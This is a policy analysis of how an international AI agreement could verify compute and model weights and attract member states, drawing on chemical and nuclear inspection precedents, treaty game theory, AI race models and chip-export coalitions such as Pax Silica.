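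Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, respond to this problem with a very low limit. Their draft treaty would ban any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. It would also prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the chip limit would make prohibited runs impractical outside monitored sites. They could reach 10²² FLOP in under three weeks, so the approval rule would depend largely on honesty. The draft relies on intelligence agencies and police, supported by supply-chain tracking, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, to find existing chips. A state that distrusts Washington or Beijing might fear that such a search would also serve other purposes.

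**Past training runs** are harder, because they have already happened. Inspectors could try something like the uranium calculation in South Africa:

unexplained compute = chips × useful operations per second × time − declared use

Suppose a state had 50,000 H100s for a year. At the chip speed assumed earlier, they could have performed 6.3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the state can account for only 5 × 10²⁶, the gap is large enough to hide a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. But there would be no gap if the chips had averaged 80% of the assumed speed. An idle chip leaves nothing to measure, unlike uranium-235, which has to come out somewhere after it enters a plant. Hourly power records would help show when the chips were in use, and would be among the first documents to ask for.

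An inspector could also repeat part of a declared run and compare the results with the developer's saved files. Scher and Thiergart say this needs a data centre both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". Repeating part of a run can confirm that the declared run took place, but it cannot rule out an undeclared one. A developer that deleted its old files might be unable to prove its account even if it is true, so states that may want to join later should tell their developers to start keeping records now.

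Model weights are the part of the declaration that inspectors can verify least. Inspectors can compute a digital fingerprint of each declared model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and use it later to confirm that the model a developer tests is the one it uses. But a copy has the same fingerprint as the original, and copying a model, unlike diverting uranium, leaves nothing missing from the declared stock. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run a copy of a trillion-parameter model. Access logs may show who could have copied the file, if nobody has edited them. A regime should ask a new member to list its models and everyone who has had access to them, but it should not treat a promise that no other copies exist as verified.

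**Staff interviews** may be the best way to find what the other methods miss, because somebody has to install hidden chips and manage a secret training run. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for a wide range of claims. But much depends on access to the right people. In October 2025 the OPCW asked to interview 23 people linked to Syria's old chemical weapons programme, and by the following January the government had told it that 11 were available (OPCW's January 2026 report). AI inspectors would have some advantages, since many researchers publish their work, change employers and move abroad, where they can speak more freely. These advantages may not last, because fewer people will need to know about a secret project as AI systems take over more research.

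### Terms for a new member

The inspection rules should be part of the AI agreement itself, as they are in the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). North Korea could delay inspections for so long because the NPT leaves the rules to a second negotiation. A new member could also apply the rules provisionally from the day it signs, as Syria did with the CWC, without waiting for its parliament to ratify.

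A joining state's first duty should be to leave things where they are. The OPCW has repeatedly asked Syria to preserve suspected sites, copy documents and record any movement of equipment, and the lost cylinders show why. A state joining an AI regime would likewise keep its logs, power records and saved models, and report any transfer of chips. It could submit its declaration after 30 days. Inspectors could probably sample the chips at its largest sites within another two or three months, if they had the staff. The search for undeclared chips and projects would have no end date.

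New members will make mistakes, and some will have inherited false records, so they should have a period, perhaps a year, to correct their declarations without penalty. After that, the regime has to decide how much uncertainty it can accept. Syria's fellow members originally required it to resolve every open question before it could vote again. In July 2026 they restored its rights anyway. Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that they did so because the new government was opening sites and handing over records. Syria's obligations and the inspections continue. The decision was sensible, because an honest government has little reason to cooperate if it cannot meet the standard. But a less honest government could open a few unimportant sites to earn the same treatment, so inspectors should choose which places and people to see first.

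States could reasonably be somewhat reluctant to declare their data centres, because hackers or bombers could use the list to choose targets, and inspectors might learn trade secrets. Syria's chemical weapons declaration was confidential, and an AI declaration would need at least that protection. Chips that report their own position could eventually help, because they might reveal only a general area. In 2024, however, Scher and Thiergart expected secure versions to take at least two more years.

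A new member could also fairly ask for proof that the founders had made the same declaration. The NPT never required its five nuclear-armed members to declare all their material, and other states have resented the exemption for decades. In an AI regime, the United States and China would have the longest declarations and probably the most to hide. If they declared first, inspectors could learn how large the errors in an honest declaration usually are before judging anyone else's.

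## Why some states stay out, and when a coalition can hold without them

A state that joins an AI regime lets inspectors into its data centres and may have to slow down its own developers. A state that stays out avoids both, and the members' caution may make it safer anyway. Economists call this free-riding. They have studied it mostly in environmental treaties, since a repaired ozone layer protects outsiders as well as members.

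No court or police force can make a state join a treaty or stay in one. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member is better off inside than outside once it takes the others' reactions into account. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled such treaties both as a choice about whether to join and as a repeated game in which members can renegotiate. In both models, treaties did little better than no cooperation when many countries shared the problem.

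### A treaty among ten states

In a simple example, ten equal states can each restrain their most dangerous AI projects. A state that does so gives every state, including itself, 1 unit of benefit, but gives up 3.5 units. Acting alone, it would have a net loss of 2.5, so without a treaty no state does it. If all ten did it, each would gain 10 − 3.5 = 6.5.

Suppose some of the states form a coalition that does whatever is best for its members as a group. If k members restrain themselves, each member gets k − 3.5 and each outsider gets k. Three members would lose by restraining themselves, so a coalition of three does nothing. Four members gain 0.5 each. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop restraining themselves and the state that left drops from 0.5 to zero, so all four stay. A fifth state would get 1.5 by joining and 4 by staying out, so it stays out.

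The coalition is therefore stable at four members. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the theory to infectious disease, uses the same test for stability, that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Even so, the ten states together get only 26 of a possible 65 units, and most of that goes to the six that did nothing.

Changing the cost of restraint gives an odd result:

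| Cost of restraint to each member | Members in the stable coalition | Total gain with that coalition | Total gain if all ten join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 |

When restraint requires little sacrifice, two of ten states find it worthwhile to act together, and the other eight can leave the restraint to them. Nearly all ten join only when there is little to gain. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett calls it a depressing result that cooperation is often hardest when it would do the most good.

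### Clauses, penalties and payments

Negotiators often add a minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only after a certain number of states ratify it. If the treaty in the example required all ten, a state that refused would get nothing, because the other states would not restrain themselves either. Joining would bring it 6.5. But the other states may not keep to the clause. Once nine had ratified and the tenth had refused, the nine would gain 5.5 each by dropping the clause and going ahead, and the tenth can foresee this. Barrett objects on similar grounds to theories in which treaty members can never renegotiate, since in reality they often do.

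A treaty's rule for when it takes effect can block it for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and several of them have never ratified it. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, had a better rule. It required only 11 ratifications, but from states that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of the harmful chemicals, and it took effect in 1989, less than 16 months after its adoption. An AI treaty could similarly base its threshold on computing capacity instead of the number of states.

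Penalties reduce the advantage of staying out more directly. A penalty of 2.5 on every outsider would cancel that advantage for the fifth state, and a larger one would make it join. The sixth state would then face the same choice, and so on up to the tenth. However, Barrett points out that punishing another state usually hurts the punishers too, and that larger punishments hurt them more. The four members in the example are only 0.5 better off than with no treaty. If cutting off trade with the outsiders hurt each member by more than that, and the outsiders still refused to join, the members would have been better off with no treaty.

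The force of a penalty also depends on how many states impose it. If each member can impose a penalty of 0.5 on an outsider, four members can impose only 2, and the fifth state still stays out. Six members can impose 3, which is enough to bring in the other four. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that linking trade to a shared benefit creates at best this kind of coordination game, in which each state wants to join if enough others do. A minimum-participation clause is much more useful when combined with a penalty than on its own. If the treaty takes effect only at six members, the early ones risk nothing while they wait, and once it takes effect, the penalty is large enough to bring in the remaining states.

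Paying states to join runs into the same problem. The fifth state's restraint is worth 4 to the existing members together, so they could afford to pay it the 2.5 it needs. But each payer would then be left with 0.875, when it could have 4 by leaving while the other four carried on. Barrett concludes that payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation a self-enforcing treaty can sustain. He argues that in the ozone treaty, payments mainly moved the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts in poor ones.

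### Which states should start

A coalition that has to start small can choose its first members. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that many international organisations have good reason to begin with a few committed states and admit others later. Suppose that three states want strict testing of AI models and seven want loose testing. If all ten write the rule and each has a veto, they will get loose testing. If the three write it first and applicants have to accept it, some of the seven may still join, because the alternative is now exclusion from a group that is already operating. The European Union grew this way, with each new member having to adopt the law that earlier members had made. The method works only if newcomers cannot vote to weaken the rule soon after they join.

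Michael Gilligan, a political scientist at New York University, disputes the assumption that a wide treaty must be a weak one. In a model he published in 2004, wide membership weakens a treaty because every member has to adopt the same policy. If members may set different levels, the treaty can admit a reluctant state without lowering the standard for the rest. Different levels would suit parts of an AI regime quite well. A country with no frontier developer could report incidents and control the resale of chips, while the United States also accepted limits on training. The approach would fail for a rule whose value depends on the least careful member.

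The advice to start with committed states fits AI poorly, because the most committed states mostly lack the strongest models. The 22 leaders who called for safety tests in September 2026 did not include those of the United States or China. A treaty among their states could set a high standard but cover very few of the developers it was meant for. Kolstad (2014) studied coalitions of countries of different sizes and found that a country's size did not change its incentive to join, but that coalitions of large countries achieved more. For limits on frontier training, size is therefore a better guide than enthusiasm to which states a coalition needs. The willing states could still do useful work by preparing the inspection rules, so that the United States and China would not have to start from nothing.

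### When one absentee can undo everything

All of this assumes that each state's restraint helps a little, whatever the others do. This is a fair assumption for some AI risks. If nine states make their developers protect model weights, thieves have fewer places to steal from, even if the tenth does nothing. But a single developer that publishes a model able to help build a biological weapon could undo the caution of all the rest.

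If the benefit of 10 in the ten-state example arrives only when every state exercises restraint, no state gains by free-riding any more, because a state that stays out gets 0 instead of 6.5. But a government might think the danger is only a fifth as large as the others believe. It would then expect a benefit of 2 from a complete agreement, less than the 3.5 it would give up by exercising restraint. It would stay out because it disagrees about the danger, and the other nine would lose the whole benefit.

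Mistrust can have the same effect even if all ten governments agree about the danger. If a government thinks that each of the other nine has an independent 85% chance of joining, it should expect only a 23% chance that all nine will join. Its expected benefit is then 2.3, which is still too little. Joining would make sense only if it thought each of the others had at least an 89% chance of joining.

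A government that doubts the danger needs different treatment from a free-rider. Shared test results and incident reports might change its mind, whereas a free-rider already believes in the danger and is relying on others to deal with it. A penalty could also work, and in this example any penalty above 1.5 would be enough. But Barrett argues that penalties are acceptable only against free-riders, since a country with no interest in the problem would be made to serve other people's priorities. He thinks compensation can make a threat against such a country fair. A government that considers AI risk exaggerated would probably put itself in this group and see a penalty without compensation as coercion.

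### Models of an AI race

The results of recent formal models of an AI race also depend heavily on how bad each government thinks a catastrophe would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that could build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant fields. Each state either races or pauses. Racing is faster, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system and ruining both countries. A state that pauses develops superintelligence more slowly, but it can still win and does not run that risk.

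The result depends on who is ahead. If the leader pauses, the laggard will pause as well only if the cost of a catastrophe is at least

C = W × P × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) / (1 − s) − 1

Here C is the cost of a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything). P is the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, s is the chance that a racer keeps control (0.85), and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, this formula and its counterparts for the other choices give the following results:

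| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Cost of a catastrophe | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no real leader) | Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 50% | 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |
| 50% | Above 8.9 | Both pause |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | Both race |
| 90% | 1.0 to 3.7 | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 90% | Above 3.7 | Both pause |

In the fifth row, the leader's caution encourages the laggard to race instead of setting an example. The leader is so likely to win that it can be careful, but the laggard's chance of winning rises from 10% if both pause to 33% if it alone races. Narrowing the gap between winning and losing would help. If the loser kept 30% of the value of a win, the laggard would pause once the harm from a catastrophe passed 2.3 instead of 3.7.

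Roussel and colleagues conclude that a pause can serve a state's own interest, and that this is becoming more likely as concern about AI rises. The first conclusion follows from their model, but the evidence for the second is weaker. It consists largely of open letters, opinion polls and government initiatives from 2023 and 2024, including the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the model, two states each choose once, hold the same view of the danger, and race until one of them wins. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a pause harder to sustain.

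Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a different view of who is reluctant. They study agreements that rely on tamper-resistant processors attached to AI chips, which could prove to outsiders how the chips are being used. In their model, two powers have an agreement worth 1 to each, and a state should stay in it if

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning < 1

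One suggested set of values is that winning a race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and that a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. With those values, the agreement holds as long as a state that broke it first would have less than a 74% chance of winning. Fast detection keeps that chance down, because the other side can respond before it falls far behind. The limit is sensitive to the value of winning, and drops to 56% if winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement.

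The same calculation applies to joining. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would expect 1.08 from a race, slightly more than the agreement offers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could make up the difference with concessions. A higher estimate of the danger would also make joining the better choice, since a 20% chance of catastrophe lowers the leader's expected value from racing to 0.96. The laggard, with a 20% chance of winning, would expect only 0.27 from a race and should want to sign.

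The leader is harder to persuade in Aarne and Petrie's model, and the laggard is harder to persuade in the model by Roussel and colleagues, mainly because the two models assume different agreements. Aarne and Petrie assume an equal deal, which is generous to the state that is behind. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause preserves the leader's advantage, so the laggard gets little for accepting it. A government that wants a weaker rival to join should therefore expect to share some of the gains, because an offer of only a freeze is likely to be refused. Aarne and Petrie's figures probably make agreement look a little too easy, because they treat defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, and racing is more tempting if a state can survive losing.

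### MIRI's case for an incomplete coalition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would cause human extinction. Its staff, Scher and colleagues, wrote the draft treaty that limits training and groups of unmonitored chips. MIRI accepts that one reckless project outside the treaty could undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint, as in the harsher form of the ten-state example. But it argues that the treaty can work without every state, because members can make it very difficult for outsiders to build anything dangerous.

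Holdouts can do harm even if they never come close to superintelligence. A member could secretly move forbidden research to a country that nobody inspects. Researchers could emigrate, and since few people can advance frontier AI, even a handful would help a foreign programme considerably. Companies that pay for safety measures could lose customers to companies that do not, and would then lobby their own governments to stay out. Members also have to monitor every non-member, which costs most at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the bill. Small countries with modest intelligence services may put off joining because of this cost.

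These harms reinforce one another, because each company that loses business and each researcher who leaves gives another government a reason to stay out. In the theory of environmental treaties, "leakage" is the movement of an activity to non-members. Barrett notes that leakage also makes penalties more believable, because members that restrict trade with outsiders are protecting their own industries. AI companies that faced cheap foreign competition would probably support an import ban for the same reason.

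MIRI's remedy has three main parts. The first is to make membership worthwhile. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would pay for technical help to poorer ones. The United States and China would pay most of the monitoring costs in the early years, so the system would already be running when a small country joined later. Members would also ban imports of AI services from non-members.

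The second part denies chips to non-members. American companies design most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest features. Members would refuse to export chips or the equipment to make them. They would also gather their own chips in monitored data centres so that outsiders could not rent them. MIRI expects the chips already outside the coalition to wear out or become obsolete.

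The third part consists of rules on people. Members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach, equip or otherwise help banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved to a non-member state to continue such work would risk arrest. The coalition would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. It would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer work, which would make them more expensive for a holdout to hire. If all this failed, the treaty would allow members to escalate from sanctions to sabotage.

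Chip controls are the strongest part of the package because they don't depend on a holdout changing its mind. In the harsher version of the ten-state example, a single doubter can ruin the agreement only if it can cause the harm, which a state without chips cannot do. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. Two years may be too optimistic, since the Emirati-backed Institute of Foundation Models says it is already only about six months behind. But the Emirates depend on imported chips, so a coalition that included the United States could slow the institute more easily than it could slow a Chinese developer.

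A holdout's existing chips are a bigger problem for the coalition than MIRI allows. If a holdout loses a fifth of its chips each year while the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold, then after one year its remaining chips could do almost five times as much as its original stock, measured by the models they could train. MIRI replies that a state with little compute would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage. This is partly right because today's sixfold rate comes from rich developers with a lot of hardware for experiments, and the treaty would stop most of their work. But a holdout could still use methods that those developers had already published or that emigrants brought with them. MIRI itself says that delay makes the task harder.

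The rules on people would also meet more resistance than the rules on chips. A ban on teaching and publishing would restrict ordinary academic work, and in the United States it would almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge. A narrower rule against working for, funding or supplying a prohibited project would be easier to defend. It would let some knowledge spread, but it would still stop a company from opening a laboratory abroad to avoid the treaty.

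### Whether the United States and China would join early

MIRI's plan depends on both the United States and China being founders. The coalition would not control most chip designs without the United States, and if China stayed out, it would face a holdout with a large home market, strong developers and its own chip industry. Scher and colleagues expect that the two together could attract or pressure nearly every other state, which is plausible given how much most countries trade with one or both. They also admit that the political will for an agreement does not exist yet.

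The reaction to Amodei's pacing proposal in September 2026 supports them. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Accord that Trump signed later that month does not regulate the speed of development. China's state-run newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

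Romero concluded from these responses that a slowdown would not happen. They are discouraging, but the Chinese complaint was about a particular offer, under which China would have accepted limits while staying behind. A laggard in the model by Roussel and colleagues would also refuse that offer. China would fare much better under the MIRI draft, which makes it one of the two initial members of the executive council. Scher and colleagues also list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. These terms address much of the Global Times's objection, but they make the treaty harder to win support for in Washington.

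China's interest in such a deal may also change with time. It cannot yet make enough advanced chips for its own developers, so access to foreign chips or shared clusters would be a real reward, and losing that access would hurt. Both the reward and the threat will weaken as its factories improve, which is a reason to make an offer soon. But a Chinese government that expects to catch up may prefer to wait and negotiate as an equal, and a state that no longer needs foreign chips would lose much less by leaving a treaty.

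Even a sincere Chinese commitment would depend on local officials. Local governments compete for investment and often protect the companies that bring it. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some officials in the northern provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. They stopped only after the central government sent its own inspectors. Provincial officials could be tempted to protect a successful AI developer in the same way. China does accept IAEA inspectors at some of its civilian nuclear sites, so foreign inspection of sensitive technology may be possible. An AI treaty should probably have its inspectors work with the central government instead of relying on provincial reports. American states and companies would also have reasons to resist, and inspectors would need equally direct access to their data centres.

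The United States and China have so far agreed to much less than a founding role in a treaty. It would make sense to start with measures that help even when some states are missing, such as incident reports and protection for model weights. A limit on frontier training could include a clause that suspends it until both countries have ratified. This clause would be more credible than the one in the ten-state example, where nine states would still have gained by going ahead without the tenth. Either power would know that pausing alone might gain only a few months, so its threat to wait for the other would be real.

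## Access to technology as a reward for joining

If the members of a regime control the supply of chips, they can reserve them for states that accept the rules. MIRI's plan would do this with shared computing clusters. Chips can serve as a reward for joining because a seller can refuse them to a particular buyer, whereas a state that restrains its AI developers also makes non-members safer. Governments have tried a similar exchange with nuclear technology since 1970.

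### The nuclear bargain

The NPT offers members access to civilian nuclear technology in return for renouncing nuclear weapons. Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge as fully as possible. Article III forbids members to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. A member that wants a reactor still has to find a willing seller and pay for it.

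For its first two decades, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave members little that outsiders could not also get. Article III required safeguards only on the exported items and the material used in them, so a state outside the treaty could buy a safeguarded reactor and build another without safeguards. The main exporters closed this gap in 1992, when they agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states with safeguards on all their nuclear material, with an exemption for the five recognised nuclear powers.

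It is hard to tell how many states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for the technology. North Korea did, but the treaty has roughly 190 members and only about 30 countries run nuclear power stations. Many joined because they did not want their neighbours to have the bomb, or because an ally pressed them. The reward also carried a risk. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats.

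### How supplier groups admit members

Supplier groups are informal clubs of states that coordinate their export controls on sensitive goods. The best known is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members made the 1992 rule. Seven governments founded it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), founded in 1987, applies its strictest controls to rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The Wassenaar Arrangement, from 1996, covers conventional weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. None of the three is a treaty, and each government decides on its own export licences.

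All three use similar criteria for admission. An applicant should make or export the relevant goods, enforce export controls, and have a good record on nonproliferation. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also considers whether the applicant belongs to the NPT or an equivalent treaty. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can keep an applicant out for any reason. Italy reportedly held up India's application to the MTCR in 2015 because India was prosecuting two Italian marines.

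A new member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) gets a vote on the rules and learns which sales other members have refused. It has no right to buy anything, but other members may license exports to it more readily. In the 1990s the United States expected most states to give something up before they joined. Argentina abandoned its Condor II missile and joined in 1993, and South Africa ended its space-rocket programme before joining in 1995. But the United States let Ukraine keep its Scud missiles when it joined in 1998.

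A government can also follow a group's rules without being a member. The MTCR calls such states adherents and formally recognises Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as adherents. Israel and Taiwan base their export controls on the groups' lists. A state can adhere quickly because members don't have to vote on it, but no one is required to check that the state complies. China promised to follow the MTCR's guidelines in the early 1990s, and the United States then spent years accusing Chinese companies of selling missile technology to Pakistan. When China applied for membership in 2004, the members turned it down.

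Adherence, in which a government follows a regime's rules without being a member, would suit AI well if it came with inspections. Any control on AI chips needs Taiwan's cooperation, but most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, which would complicate its membership of any formal body. As an adherent, Taiwan could apply the same export rules as the members from the first day.

### India

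India refused to sign the NPT in 1968 because it considered the treaty discriminatory. Its first test came after the treaty's 1967 cut-off for nuclear-weapon states, so from then on it could have joined only by giving up its weapons. It tested five more devices in 1998. By then exporters had largely stopped supplying it with reactors and fuel, and its power stations later ran short of uranium.

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed on a way around this. India would separate its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones and place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards. It would also sign an Additional Protocol, tighten its export controls, refrain from spreading enrichment technology and continue its moratorium on testing. In return, the United States would change its own law and ask the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from the 1992 rule.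 India chose which sites to call civilian. It listed 14 of the 22 power reactors it had in operation or under construction and left the other eight uninspected.

The group granted the exemption on 6 September 2008, after Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had held out for stricter conditions. India could now buy reactors and fuel for its civilian programme without joining the NPT or giving up any weapons. It bought uranium from Kazakhstan, Russia, Canada and others, but an Indian law on accident liability deterred Western reactor builders for more than a decade.

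India then sought seats in the supplier groups themselves, including the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological materials:

| Supplier group | Founded | India | Is China a member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Exempt since 2008; applied in 2016 and still outside | Yes |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Joined in January 2018 | No |
| MTCR | 1987 | Joined in June 2016 | No |
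| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Joined in December 2017 | No |

India has joined every export control group in which China has no vote, but it remains outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where China has one. China argues that new members must belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and that any exception should rest on criteria open to other states, including its partner Pakistan. India already has most of the commercial benefits of membership, but it has no vote on the group's rules. It therefore had no say in 2011, when the group decided to allow sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology only to NPT members.

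Supporters of the 2008 deal point out that 34 years of exclusion had not disarmed India. The deal put more reactors under inspection and gave India a reason to control its exports. It also gave India more to lose from another nuclear test, which it has not conducted since 1998.

Critics reply that India kept its weapons and still received what states such as Brazil and South Africa had renounced weapons to get. Imported uranium also let India save its own for bombs. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put India's arsenal at 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and about 180 in 2025. Pakistan's arsenal grew even faster from a similar starting point, so the rivalry between the two may explain much of India's increase. Pakistan has cited the deal as a reason for blocking talks on a treaty to end the production of bomb material, and China later sold Pakistan several more reactors.

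No state has left the NPT over the India deal, so the critics' worst fears were wrong. But they are right about the form of the deal, even if bringing India closer was sensible, because an exemption for one country gave the others no way to earn the same treatment. Rafael Grossi, a former chair of the group, tried to fix this in December 2016 with a draft list of commitments for any applicant outside the NPT, but the members could not agree on it. An AI regime could avoid the problem by publishing its terms for late entrants at the start. It should also avoid sorting states permanently by what they had built by a certain date. Otherwise a country that trains its first frontier model a year after that date could be in India's position, with nothing to gain from joining unless it gives the model up.

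### Chips in exchange for safety rules

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes the closest AI equivalent of the NPT bargain. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state until an international AI agency had found that the state complied with common safeguards. The state would have to regulate its own frontier developers and keep track of its chips. A state that failed the assessment could fix the problems and ask to be assessed again.

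Belfield would build up to this in four phases. Chip sellers would first report every transfer to a registry, which could start with six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft. Random audits would follow, with the last recorded holder responsible for any missing chip. Manufacturers would then add security features to the chips, such as a way to confirm their location. Members would withhold chips from states outside the system only in the fourth phase. He expects the process to take years or decades, so it would do little about an entrant that appears in 2027.

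The plan needs only a few founders because, as Belfield notes, many steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods. The restriction would also be narrow, since the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Belfield considers the objections that states would smuggle chips or build their own, that the agreement would divide the world into haves and have-nots, and that it would antagonise China. He answers the last by arguing that export controls already deny China these chips, while his agreement would at least give it a way to get them.

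His plan also assumes, less plausibly now, that frontier training will keep needing more chips, until a single run takes tens of millions of them by 2030. He concedes that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case, and Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP is evidence of such improvements. If a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips instead of tens of millions, it is much harder to set a number of chips that lets a country serve its hospitals and businesses but not train a dangerous model.

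*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a wider package. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and stop non-members from undercutting either commitment. Sharing the benefits would compensate states for the burdens of the other two. The countries that gain most from AI would owe something to the rest, and each recipient could choose what it needed from options such as cheap access to models, help adapting them to local languages and needs, reserved computing capacity, training or cash.

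O'Keefe would leave regulation to national governments, with inspections by a central organisation and reviews by other members. A state that broke the rules could lose its access to frontier hardware and software. He warns that governments may go easy on their own leading companies, and easier still on AI projects they run themselves. He also recognises that chips have many more harmless uses than bomb-grade uranium. This makes them a better reward than reactors, which most countries never wanted. It also makes denying access harsher, because a country without chips may lose medical and business tools as well as the means to train a dangerous model.

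### What Washington asks of its partners

American policy came closest to these proposals in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued its "diffusion rule". The rule let eighteen close partners buy AI chips fairly freely and blocked almost all sales to China and other states under arms embargoes. It capped most other countries at about 50,000 advanced chips until 2027, though a government could double its cap by agreeing with Washington on security and export controls. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for keeping some form of country tiers, with better terms for partners such as India, Israel and Poland, and for using chips as leverage in deals with undecided states.

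Individual deals replaced the country tiers in US chip export rules. During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, with conditions on security and reporting. Even at the speed of the older H100, 35,000 chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in under three months. The conditions are mainly meant to keep the technology out of Chinese hands. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) argued that safeguards on Gulf data centres should also keep the two states from overtaking the United States in computing power.

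Under the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, groups of American companies propose packages of chips, models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers, and the US government can help finance them. The companies must obey export controls, but the order does not require the buyer's government to regulate frontier AI.

The broadest arrangement is Pax Silica, a coalition led by the State Department to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and AI systems. It grew from seven signatories in December 2025 to 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), and The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* put the number at 26 in November. Members include Japan, Britain, India, Germany, the United Arab Emirates and the EU. In the founding *Pax Silica Declaration*, signatories commit to trying to give "trusted partners"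 access to every level of AI technology. The declaration is not binding and does not define "trusted partners".

In practice, economic assets seem to decide who gets in. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, called Pax Silica a "coalition of capabilities" that reflects each country's industries and companies (Semafor, *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration's Pax Silica agreement*, 2026). He attributed Norway's admission to its sovereign wealth fund and minerals (Banjo, *US to announce Norway's inclusion in Pax Silica group*, 2026). The Emirates brought energy and money and wanted American chips in return (Varghese, *Major move*). Members can also invest in joint projects, and Helberg has promised them faster customs treatment for AI goods shipped through Panama (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026).

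None of these entry terms concerns model testing. A separate statement that 35 countries signed in June commits them to favour growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The US now rewards states partly for limiting AI regulation, whereas O'Keefe wanted to reward them for regulating frontier AI. Pax Silica members can still regulate, as the EU does by enforcing its AI Act, but a state with no safety rules can join if it has the right minerals.

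Ten members of the Pax Silica coalition signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. They agreed on broad categories of technology and infrastructure to protect and planned five working groups, including one on AI security, according to the copy of the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). A joint list of protected technologies should follow, according to Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*. Supplier groups depend on such lists, so Pax Silica could become such a group. If its members ever adopted safety rules, it could then withhold chips from a state that ignored them.

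### The demand to choose a side

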